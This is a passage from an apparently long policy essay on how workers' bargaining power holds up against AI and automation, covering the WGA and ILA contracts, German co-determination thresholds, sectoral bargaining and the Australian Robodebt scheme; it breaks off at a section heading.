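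The screenwriters' new contract (WGA, 2026) keeps the 2023 rules on AI and adds one on training. A studio that sells a licence to train AI on writers' scripts must notify the union, which can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The studio doesn't have to pay writers anything. The notice rule covers only licences to unaffiliated companies for AI systems that are on sale to the public, so a studio could train a private system on its own scripts without triggering it. The union has reserved the right to argue that training on some writers' work breaches their existing rights, and a court or an arbitrator might accept that argument.

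The union used most of its leverage to secure funding for health insurance. Studios will put an estimated $280 million of new money into the writers' health fund over four years, and WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the union accepted the longer contract to get it. Most minimum pay rates will rise by 1.5% in the first year, compared with 5% in 2023.

The health fund was short of money partly because the film and television business had shrunk and there were fewer writing jobs, according to the WGA summary. The summary does not list AI as a cause. But studios pay into the fund as a percentage of what writers earn, so any loss of work leaves less money for everyone's health care. A union in that position has to bargain to keep what it already had before it can ask for more protection from AI.

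### Why these workers could win

Dockworkers had an unusually strong position because they controlled ports that a great deal of trade has to pass through. The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. If they stop work, factories run out of parts and shops run out of stock. Employers had offered a pay rise of nearly 50% just before the strike, and three days into it they agreed to 62%. Writers have a weaker position because studios can show finished programmes for months before they run out, and the writers' 2023 strike lasted nearly five months.

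Both groups also bargain with nearly all of their main employers at once. A shipping company can't easily avoid the ILA by sending a container to another port on the same coast, and most large studios have signed the writers' agreement. But only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, so most people whose work AI could do have nobody to negotiate AI rules like the writers' Article 72 for them.

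The most important condition for these contracts may be that employers could not yet replace the workers. In 2024, East and Gulf coast ports lacked the equipment to run without dockworkers, and in 2023, few people thought an AI system could write a good television series.

Copyright gives studios another reason to hire writers. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a studio that filmed a script written entirely by AI might not be able to stop others from copying the script. The 2023 agreement lets studios reject AI material for this reason. Writers therefore have some leverage that doesn't depend on being better than the software, but Congress could remove it by changing the law.

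### When the contracts run out

The dockworkers' contract bans fully automated ports "during the term of this Master Contract", which ends on 30 September 2030, five months after the writers' contract does. It states that its formula for moving people up the pay scale will continue in later contracts, but its article on automation has no such sentence.

Under federal labour law, most terms of an expired contract stay in force while the two sides negotiate a new one, although an employer could argue that a ban limited to the contract's term has ended. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can impose its last offer. The union can then strike, but by that stage a strike may do the employer little harm.

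Dockworkers have an advantage over screenwriters because cranes take years to order and build. An employer that obeys the ban until 2030 will not have a fully automated terminal ready for a strike the next day, so the ban protects the union's leverage at the next negotiation as well as its members' jobs until then. A studio, by contrast, could start using a better AI system immediately.

This may also explain why the ILA fought so hard over the stacking cranes. If a crane already does 95% of its work by itself, an employer might be able to replace the operator with new software once the contract allows it. Each crane a port installs before 2030 could make the next strike less effective, even with an ILA member at the controls.

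The people who repair the machines might keep some leverage. The contract reserves crane maintenance for ILA members, even if employers switch to batteries or hydrogen, and requires employers to train them. An automated port could keep running through a short strike by mechanics, but probably not a long one. However, there would be far fewer mechanics than dockworkers today, and the clause that gives them the work also expires in 2030.

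If automation left a port with no dockworkers, the former workers would keep money that employers had already paid and pensions they had already earned. The payments on containers could in principle continue, because employers owe them for each ton of cargo, not for each hour of work. But the money tops up the pay of eligible employees and funds their health care, so the union would have to persuade employers to keep paying it to people they no longer employed. The West Coast union got its guarantee in 1960 because it still had work rules it could give up in exchange.

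Workers who can't threaten a strike would have to rely on legislation instead, such as laws that extend union agreements to a whole industry or restrict dismissal by algorithm. Such laws don't expire every few years as union contracts do, though a later legislature can repeal them. They would also do little for people no company had hired.

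## German co-determination and other rights that depend on having employees

German law gives employees a say in how their employer uses software without having to strike. They can elect a works council at their workplace, and in larger companies they also help choose the board. This legal right to share in company decisions is called *co-determination*, and unlike an American union contract, it doesn't expire after a few years. But German law mostly decides who gets these rights by counting employees, so a company can end its obligation to provide them by replacing enough people with AI.

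### Works councils

The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's official translation, provides for a works council in any workplace that normally has at least five permanent employees with a vote. Councils serve for four years. Members do council work in paid time, and the employer pays for the election. Three employees or a union can start the process of setting up a council, but nobody has to, and most eligible workplaces don't have one.

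A council's strongest power over AI comes from a rule about surveillance. An employer can introduce technical monitoring devices, including software, only if the council agrees, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for investors. If they can't agree, an arbitration board with a neutral chair decides. So the council has no permanent veto, but it can hold out for conditions, such as a promise that managers won't use the data to discipline anyone.

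Courts apply the rule to any equipment that can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends to do with it. Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms, reports that courts have applied it even to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet. Most workplace AI systems record who used them and for what, so they would usually count too. But in 2024 Hamburg's labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did on them.

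Employers must also give works councils the documents they need throughout an AI project and pay for an outside expert, as Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains. A council normally has to show that it needs an expert, but since 2021 it has not had to do so when it has to assess AI. Once the European Union's rules on high-risk AI take effect, employers will also have to tell workers' representatives before using such a system.

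The Act forbids works councils to organise strikes, but a council can withhold its consent. If the employer goes ahead without it, the council can ask a labour court to order the system switched off. An employer that defies a court order after a gross violation faces a fine of at most €10,000 each time. A large company would hardly notice that fine, so the order matters more.

None of this depends on how much the employer needs its workers. But the surveillance rule protects employees from being monitored, so it doesn't help when software has replaced a whole department and no employees are left to monitor. If an insurer closes its 40-person claims office and lets AI settle the claims, the works council may have almost no say over the AI system, even if it had a strong say over every tool those 40 people used.

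### Compensation for lost jobs

German law deals with the lost jobs separately. A company with more than 20 voting employees that plans a major change, such as closing a department or introducing fundamentally new working methods, has to negotiate with the works council over whether and how to make the change, and over a *social plan* to compensate the people who lose out. An arbitration board can impose a social plan on the employer but can't forbid the change.

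Suppose a company with 2,100 employees at one site wants to replace 200 of them with AI. Those 200 earn an average of €4,000 a month and have worked there for 12 years. German negotiators often start a social plan from half a month's pay for each year of service, which comes to €24,000 each, or €4.8 million in total. The company would save €9.6 million a year in wages, so it would recover the cost of the social plan in six months, leaving aside the price of the AI. The money would help the 200 people, but it is unlikely to deter the company from replacing them.

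The dismissed employees might not get a social plan. If a change consists only of dismissals, the conciliation board can impose a plan on a workplace of this size only when at least 10% of the staff are to be dismissed, and 200 out of 2,100 is 9.5%. To avoid this threshold, the works council would have to argue that the AI amounts to a new way of working. A company can also avoid dismissals by leaving jobs unfilled when people retire, in which case it may not owe anyone a social plan.

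### Half the seats, then a third, then none

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The Co-determination Act (juris, *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer*, 1976) gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board if the company normally employs more than 2,000 people. The One-Third Participation Act (juris, *Gesetz über die Drittelbeteiligung der Arbeitnehmer im Aufsichtsrat*, 2004) gives them a third of the seats in smaller companies that employ more than 500.

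Employee representatives with half the seats have less than half the power, because the shareholders' representatives choose the chair if the board can't agree on one, and the chair has a second vote when there is a tie. On a board of 12, the six employee representatives can win a vote against the chair only if a shareholder representative votes with them. With a third of the seats, they would have four votes and would need three of the eight shareholder representatives.

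The table follows the imaginary company as it automates, assuming that everyone works at one site and that the board keeps 12 members.

| Employees | Employee seats on the board | Works council members |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 6 | 19 |
| 1,900 | 4 | 17 |
| 450 | 0 | 11 |
| 45 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first cut removes less than a tenth of the jobs but a third of the employees' seats on the board. At 450 employees, the workforce has no seats, although the company may make and sell as much as before. The works council lasts much longer, but it deals mainly with workplace conditions, while the board oversees the strategy that determines how many people will work there.

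The thresholds give owners another reason to cut jobs. A company that normally employs 2,001 people could reduce its employees' share of the board from half to a third by cutting one job.

Some older companies are exceptions. The 1994 reform of company law let new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees do without employee directors, but corporations registered before 10 August 1994 had to keep them unless they were family-owned. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2012 that this requirement applies to any such company with at least five employees (Omnilex, 2012). If the company in the table were an old stock corporation of this kind, its workers would keep a third of the seats even if it had only 450 employees, or 45.

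Other exceptions leave employees with fewer seats. Neither law covers media companies, charities or churches. In company groups, the One-Third Participation Act counts a subsidiary's staff towards the parent's total only if the two have a formal control agreement or the parent has fully integrated the subsidiary. A parent that controls three 450-person companies without either arrangement may therefore have no employee directors, even though 1,350 people work for it.

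A company can also convert into a European Company, a legal form available across the EU. Its management and employees then negotiate over board seats, and the result usually stays fixed as the company grows, which has helped companies avoid the German thresholds. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), a research foundation linked to Germany's trade unions, found that only one in six European Companies with more than 2,000 staff gives employees half the seats. It also counted more than 800 companies that illegally fail to apply the one-third rule, compared with about 1,500 that apply it.

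The same legal form might help workers in a shrinking company. If employees held half the board seats when the company converted, they could generally keep them after automation cut its workforce below 2,000.

### How long the rights last after the jobs go

Employee directors don't lose their seats as soon as a company's staff falls to 2,000. The thresholds refer to the number of people a company *normally* employs, so courts look at staffing over a longer period and at the company's plans. Management then has to announce that the board no longer has the right composition. If nobody goes to court within a month, the old seats expire after the next shareholders' meeting, or six months after that month ends at the latest. In an undisputed case, employees can go from half the seats to a third within about seven months of the announcement.

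A court challenge takes longer, which can help either side. In a Bavarian case reported by Gesetze Bayern (2022), a company denied that it normally had more than 2,000 employees. It also argued that a board election was void because nobody had gone through the formal procedure first.

Germany's older law for coal and steel companies takes longer to lapse. It gives employees half the supervisory board seats in companies with more than 1,000 employees, and it continues to apply until a company has failed to meet the conditions for six financial years in a row. Parliament could use the same delay for companies that automate. Employees wouldn't keep the seats permanently, but they would still hold them when many of the decisions about which jobs to automate were made.

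Works councils also have some protection of this kind. The law requires an early election if, two years after the last one, staff numbers have fallen by at least half and by at least 50 people. Otherwise a council can usually finish its term, though members who lose their jobs must leave. If the whole workplace closes, the council stays in office as long as needed to protect employees' rights in the closure, including their social plan. During that time it acts for people who no longer work there, but only to settle what the company owes them.

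### What employee directors change

The 1994 reform created a good test of whether employee directors make a difference. A small stock corporation registered in July 1994 had to give its employees a third of the board seats, but an almost identical one registered in September did not. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies registered before and after the cutoff. They also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check whether something else had caused the differences.

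Jäger and colleagues found that companies with employee directors had more capital, both in total and per worker. Opponents of employee directors had predicted that owners would invest less, for fear that workers would claim the returns. Companies with employee directors also outsourced less and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce. Wages were no higher for comparable workers, and there was no clear effect on profits.

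These results weaken the claim that employee directors deter investment. They also weaken the hope that such directors would keep machines out, since companies with employee directors used more equipment per worker. Employee directors may accept new machinery because it makes the remaining jobs more secure, and most equipment in that period still needed an operator. The study covers boards where employees held a third of the seats, mostly at small companies, so it doesn't show how a board with equal numbers of employee and shareholder directors would vote on replacing most of the workforce.

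Employees hold half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board. A special law requires two-thirds of the board to approve a decision to build or move a factory, so the employees' half can block one. In December 2024, after short strikes, the company and the union agreed to cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030 without compulsory redundancies. The employees did not prevent the cuts, but they influenced how they would be made. The strikes also contributed, so the result can't be attributed to the board seats alone.

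There is less evidence on works councils, and much of it predates current AI. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, used a 2016 survey of workplaces. Those with works councils had less digital technology than similar ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology. This suggests that councils welcome technology that reduces physical strain and are warier of other kinds, although workplaces that elect councils may differ from those that don't in ways the study could not measure.

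### Who makes the decision, and who does the job

Other laws give rights directly to individual workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* summarises it as a right to understand and challenge management by algorithm, with limits on intrusive surveillance and human review of important decisions. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

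*Breaking AI's Black Box*, an essay in the conservative magazine Commonplace, says that four American states (New York, Illinois, Colorado and California) have adopted parts of a system in which workers get an explanation of what the AI did and can appeal to a person with the authority to overrule it. California's legislators have been trying since 2025 to ban dismissals decided by software alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first version that year.

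These laws restrict who may decide to dismiss a worker, but not who or what may do the worker's job. Under the EU directive, a delivery company can't let an algorithm close a rider's account. But if the company replaced its riders with robots, a manager could close all their accounts, and this would satisfy the riders' right to a human decision.

Ordinary dismissal law does little more to prevent replacement. German courts generally accept an employer's business decision to abolish a job. They check that the job has really gone, that the company had no other vacancy for the employee, and that it considered age, length of service and family responsibilities when choosing whom to dismiss. Showing that AI now does the work is usually enough to explain why the job has gone.

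Rights against automated decisions are still worth having, because software makes mistakes and an unfairly dismissed driver may need the money next week. But a manager has to properly consider each case. A manager who gets 300 recommended dismissals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If the manager never overrules the software, the company obeys the letter of the law but hardly changes what it does.

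Governments could try to influence whether firms replace workers. The dockworkers' contract on the US East and Gulf coasts bans fully automated terminals, but few laws do anything similar. According to Ramamurti, Japan's subsidies for firms that automate often require them to retrain staff or keep jobs. A firm can still refuse the subsidy and replace its workers, so these conditions work only while the subsidy is worth more to the firm than the wages it would save.

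State laws on AI in the workplace also face federal opposition. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one that mainly requires notice, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The leading bill in Congress would limit what states can demand of AI developers but would leave in place state rules for businesses that use AI, which include most employers.

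### Bargaining for a whole industry

Commonplace proposes requiring American companies with 500 or more employees to consult their workers before introducing AI that affects pay, hours or conditions. At workplaces without a union, workers would elect at least five representatives. The employer would still make the decision, but it would have to wait until the consultation finished and explain its decision in writing. The proposal shares a weakness with German co-determination, because the rights depend on the number of employees. A company that used automation to cut its workforce to 499 would no longer be covered, at least until the rules were extended to smaller workplaces.

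Sectoral bargaining avoids that threshold. One or more unions negotiate with many employers at once, and the agreement then applies to every workplace in an industry or region, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains. A firm with three employees must follow the same rules as a firm with 3,000. An agreement for call centres could require every company, even one that has dismissed its last employee, to pay into a retraining fund for each call that AI handles, much as ports pay dockworkers' funds for each ton of container cargo.

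It would also address the complaint that a firm which consults its workers will fall behind one that doesn't, because domestic rivals would have to consult theirs too. But foreign rivals would not, and a call centre can move abroad more easily than a port.

American law makes this difficult because the National Labor Relations Act regulates bargaining in most private companies and generally stops states from setting up their own systems. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, proposes that Congress lift that restriction for multi-employer bargaining over AI. Massachusetts and California have started by setting up bargaining systems for rideshare drivers, whom the Act doesn't cover.

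States can also set up industry boards, on which workers, employers and the government agree on minimum standards. Six states and three cities have them, according to the Center for American Progress's *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining*. California's council for fast-food restaurants is the best-known example. A model state law for such boards, in *Expansive Board* (2026) from Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, mentions AI as a problem too large for bargaining at one company. It also declares that the state has an interest in "displacing labor market competition". That wording matters because competitors who agree on wages may break antitrust law, while a board under state supervision has a defence.

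Unions in sectoral bargaining still need a way to make employers agree, usually a strike, so AI weakens them there as it does at a single port. An industry board can issue standards without a strike because the state enforces them. If the industry had no workers left, the board could keep its standards, but somebody would have to decide who filled the workers' seats.

Cost is a serious objection to both a wage board and a charge on automated work. If the board raises wages while AI keeps getting cheaper, employers have more reason to buy AI. The charge would avoid this, but customers, including people who had lost their jobs to AI, might pay for it through higher prices.

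Speed may be the bigger problem. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections and will have at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats. But *Potential NLRB and Labor Law Shifts After 2026 Midterms* (2026), by the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis, points out that most bills need 60 votes there. The president could also veto them. Rhinehart (2026), in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, blames Republicans for repeatedly blocking stronger labour law. A German works council can object to a new system now, although it too may struggle when the supplier updates the software every few weeks.

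### Unions for people without jobs

A union usually loses touch with members who lose their jobs, just when they most need help. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting unions and other worker organisations run unemployment insurance. Someone who lost a job could choose a union's fund instead of the state's, and the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits. The fund would pay them and help with training and finding a new job. Payroll contributions from workers and employers, along with federal subsidies, would finance the insurance.

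Several European countries have a version of this, which economists call the *Ghent system* after the Belgian city. It gives people a reason to join a union even if they never expect to strike, and the Center for American Progress's *Worker rights and opportunities* lists it among the policies that raise membership. In a poll for the organisation that published Hertel-Fernandez's proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

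Payroll contributions shrink with the payroll. Suppose 100 people each earn $50,000 a year when they have a job and get $25,000 when they don't. If four are out of work, the other 96 must contribute about 2% of their pay to support them, but if 20 are out of work, the other 80 must contribute 12.5%. Long before AI did most jobs, the fund would depend on federal subsidies, and Congress could then cut it as Alaska's legislature has cut the dividend.

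Such funds depend on government policy. In 2007 a new centre-right government in Sweden sharply raised what many workers paid for unemployment insurance, and union membership fell from 77% of employees in 2006 to 71% in 2008.

A union of unemployed people could not strike, but its members, staff and list of addresses could help with the coordination problem in Weingast's game. If it paid benefits to a million people every month, it could tell them all at once that Congress planned to cut the money, and help them vote together. That would be valuable even in a country where nobody had the leverage to strike. Critics could fairly object that taxpayers would be subsidising one side in politics, and a hostile government could use that objection to close the funds.

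### Who should hold the seats

A parliament could also preserve employees' board seats as the workforce shrinks, by freezing their share of the seats at its highest level or basing the threshold on a company's sales instead of its number of employees. The difficulty is deciding who would vote. At the imaginary company, 2,100 employees elect six directors, or one for every 350 people. If the seats were frozen and only 45 employees remained, they would elect one director for every seven or eight people. Forty-five well-paid engineers might be as easy to win over with favours as the voters in Britain's tiny constituencies before 1832, and they would have little reason to vote in the interests of the 2,055 people whose jobs had gone.

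Former employees could keep their votes instead. British law offers a precedent by requiring that members of a workplace pension scheme, including pensioners, nominate at least a third of its trustees. The trustees negotiate with the employer over how much it pays into the fund, so retired workers have some influence over a company that no longer employs them. But the trustees oversee the pension fund and have no vote on the company's decisions. The electorate would also disappear as former employees died, and it would never include young people whom no company had hired.

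German law already allows workers' representatives to come from outside the company. On a 12-member board, union representatives hold two of the six employee seats. Letting residents of a town or region elect directors would be a larger step, but the residents would remain after the jobs had gone, and an automated factory would still use their roads and water. Unlike Sanders's fund, this wouldn't require public ownership of shares.

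Shareholders would object that residents risk none of their own money and might vote for local spending that bankrupts the company. Workers on German boards have a strong interest in keeping their employer in business, which may be one reason owners have tolerated them. Residents would have that interest only if the company provided something they would miss, such as local taxes. They would also know much less about the business than its workers do.

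Residents would also find it harder to enforce their rights. If a company shut them out of the boardroom, they could only go to court, whereas employees can also stop work while the company still needs them.

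## Robodebt: unlawful welfare debts issued by software in Australia

People who live on welfare benefits can't put pressure on a government by going on strike, so they rely on officials, tribunals and courts to keep it within the law. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used software to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that the method might be unlawful, but it took nearly five years and a court case to stop it.

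Robodebt was a simple rule-based program that compared income figures. The lawyer Raymond Sun calls it "not technically an AI system" in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. A modern AI system could read payslips and write to employers, as officials once did, and might make fewer mistakes of this kind. Robodebt is still relevant to AI because it let the government demand money without an official examining each case. Its flaw was fairly easy to find, since anyone who knew the rule could check the arithmetic. The mistakes of an AI system that weighed dozens of factors could be much harder to prove.

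### How averaging created a debt

Under Australia's Social Security Act, the size of a benefit depends on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. People report those earnings to Centrelink, which pays the benefits and was then part of the Department of Human Services. Employers report earnings to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. The software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the benefit rules allowed, the software treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment.

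Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and lawfully receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. If her employer reports the A$26,000 for the whole year, averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. On an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$100, so the software would calculate that she had been overpaid A$400 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,200, which the department's 10% "recovery fee" would raise to A$5,720, even though she owes nothing.

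Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many benefit recipients don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week

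The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, produced the fullest account of what happened. According to its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officials had compared Centrelink's records with tax data for years. They used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to investigate, and picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, make the employer supply details.

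After September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 notices a week. The government had planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. At the old rate, these reviews would have taken about 43 years. The government later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. They had to show that the tax figure was misleading, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Many letters went to old addresses, and if nobody answered, the software used the average. By late January 2017 it had produced debts in this way for 99,404 people, 76% of those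 who had been through the online system.

Centrelink could then collect the money without going to court. If a current recipient didn't arrange to repay within 28 days, it automatically withheld part of their benefit. It could also order money to be taken from former recipients' tax refunds and bank accounts. Software generated the vast majority of these orders, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, as Michael West Media's *Grossly disappointing* (2026) reported. People like her had to challenge the government to get their money back, whereas an ordinary creditor would usually have had to prove the debt before taking any money.

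### Seven warnings

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. The table shows how long before that date each main warning came.

| Date | Who raised the problem | Time until the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | 4 years 11 months |
| December 2016 | Newspapers and welfare groups | 2 years 11 months |
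| January 2017 | A Centrelink employee, through a journalist | 2 years 10 months |
| March 2017 | A member of the appeals tribunal | 2 years 8 months |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | 1 year 3 months |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors | 8 months |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | 2 months |

The first warning came from lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy, who said that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers in a memo that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan. By 3 March the version meant for cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. A cabinet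 committee approved it on 25 March.

This kept the question away from parliament, which could have refused to change the law. A bill would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission was certain that the bill would have met opposition.

Staff had less power than the lawyers. In the 2015 pilots, only around 40% of people made contact, which suggested that about 60% of reviews would end in a debt based on averaging. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. Staff could not check the software's results against evidence that people had already provided. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, took less than 15 minutes to dictate a reply that did not address the incorrect debts. The department dismissed the employee's claims but brought in a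 manual check, which the Royal Commission took as a sign that some of the claims were true.

By then the media had published many stories about false debts, including an account of a young man's suicide. Ministers attacked the critics and said they were recovering taxpayers' money. The department paused the online system in January 2017, but only to fix practical problems, and restarted it a few months later. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after they were accused under the scheme of owing money. Their deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases, but neither department reviewed the method.

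Voters could have removed the government in May 2019 but re-elected it. According to Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, averaging produced unlawful debts against 433,000 people, less than 3% of the Australian electorate. Unlike pensioners, these people were too few to decide an election by themselves. Many other voters believed that welfare fraud was common, although the Royal Commission heard evidence that it was minuscule.

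### An ombudsman's approval

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the scheme in January 2017. When his office asked about the law, the Department of Social Services sent a new opinion from one of its own lawyers. The opinion said that Centrelink could use averages "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department sent the 2014 advice only after the Ombudsman pressed for it, and then falsely claimed that officials had changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns.

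In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. He had been able to threaten the departments with a critical report, but they misled him, and ministers could then quote his favourable report to journalists, opposition politicians and a Senate committee. When he raised the legal question again in 2018, Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

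### The rulings nobody saw

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, its first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who then led the tribunal (Kyrou, 2024). In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averages of tax data could not prove a debt. The department had declined his invitation to the hearing and sent written arguments that did not address whether averaging was lawful.

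Human Services followed the tribunal's orders for each person who won but kept using averages for everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal's first tier sits in private and did not publish its decisions. The second tier usually published its decisions, so an appeal by the department would have made the argument public. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, later admitted that she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

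Secrecy also made it hard for recipients to act together. Hundreds of them had won the same argument, but the next person to receive a debt notice had no published ruling to point to. In Weingast's terms, recipients lacked a focal point. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who said in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding these rulings or appealing against them.

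Each defeat also cost the department little. Jones puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, or about A$4,000 per person. At that rate, losing all 431 cases would have cost the government roughly A$1.7 million. It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, a thousand times as much. The tribunal was a weak enforcer because it could cancel only one debt at a time, while the system could send out thousands more the following week.

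### How the courts stopped it

In August 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version. In 2019 two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court, which could rule publicly on whether averaging was lawful.

In the first case, *Masterton*, government solicitors advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging. But the solicitors had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averages could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the same period. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*. As part of the settlement, the court declared in November that averaged income was not enough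 to establish a debt.

The declaration succeeded where the tribunal's rulings had failed because it was public and its reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. It also succeeded because ministers and officials, who still controlled the software, accepted it.

A class action began on the day of the government's announcement, but the government did not agree to refund the money until May 2020, when the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of the case. A court had already found averaged income an inadequate basis for a debt, but the government agreed to refunds only because it faced a much larger defeat.

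### What the software changed and what people decided

People made the decisions that broke the law. Officials at Human Services designed the scheme, and ministers defended it. The Royal Commission blamed a political climate in which ministers wanted savings and officials were eager to oblige. In January 2015, Morrison had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

Putting employees back in charge of each case would not necessarily have prevented this. In 2015, before the online system was ready, the department ran a manual version in which staff did the reviews but still used tax data to raise debts when people didn't reply. So officials were willing to apply the same method when their managers told them to.

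Automation let the department apply the method to far more people. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, officials would have completed about 80,000 in four years. Even if every review had used averaging and produced a false debt, the total would have been less than a fifth of the number of people who received unlawful debts. Robodebt also raised a debt unless somebody stopped it, whereas under the old system an officer had to decide to pursue each file. An official's refusal to take part would therefore have had less effect.

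The online system performed so badly that the department unexpectedly had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to deal with enquiries. These workers could have caused disruption by walking out, but temporary workers are easy to replace and usually have less job security than permanent officials.

Two official inquiries disagree about how much ministers and officials knew. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed so much that it no longer needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that some officials had honestly changed their minds. Compliance staff had long used averages when they looked for better evidence and found none, and these officials came to see the automated version as the same practice, even though it used averages without that search.

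The anti-corruption commission also accepted Morrison's evidence that he had relied on his departments' assurances. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that year's budget, and ministers mostly read summaries. If this is right, a misleading document could get through cabinet without any minister acting dishonestly, because each assumed someone else had checked the law.

### Compensation and penalties

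The government first settled the class action for A$112 million, and the Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2021. Lawyers for the recipients appealed in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered to share the money. That works out at an average of A$3,800 each. One of those registered, Katherine Prygodicz, had led the original action after Centrelink twice pursued her for more than A$14,000.

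Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Taxpayers bore that cost, so it may do little to deter an official or minister from trying something similar.

Penalties for individuals have been much lighter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of Human Services, had breached its code of conduct. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, in a statement reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. But an independent inspector found that the head of the anti-corruption commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving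 one of the six, and a former High Court judge then decided the investigation should go ahead.

In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors because it thought there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal conviction. A criminal court could not have used some of the most important admissions, which came out during the commission's own investigation.

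### Which reforms are in force

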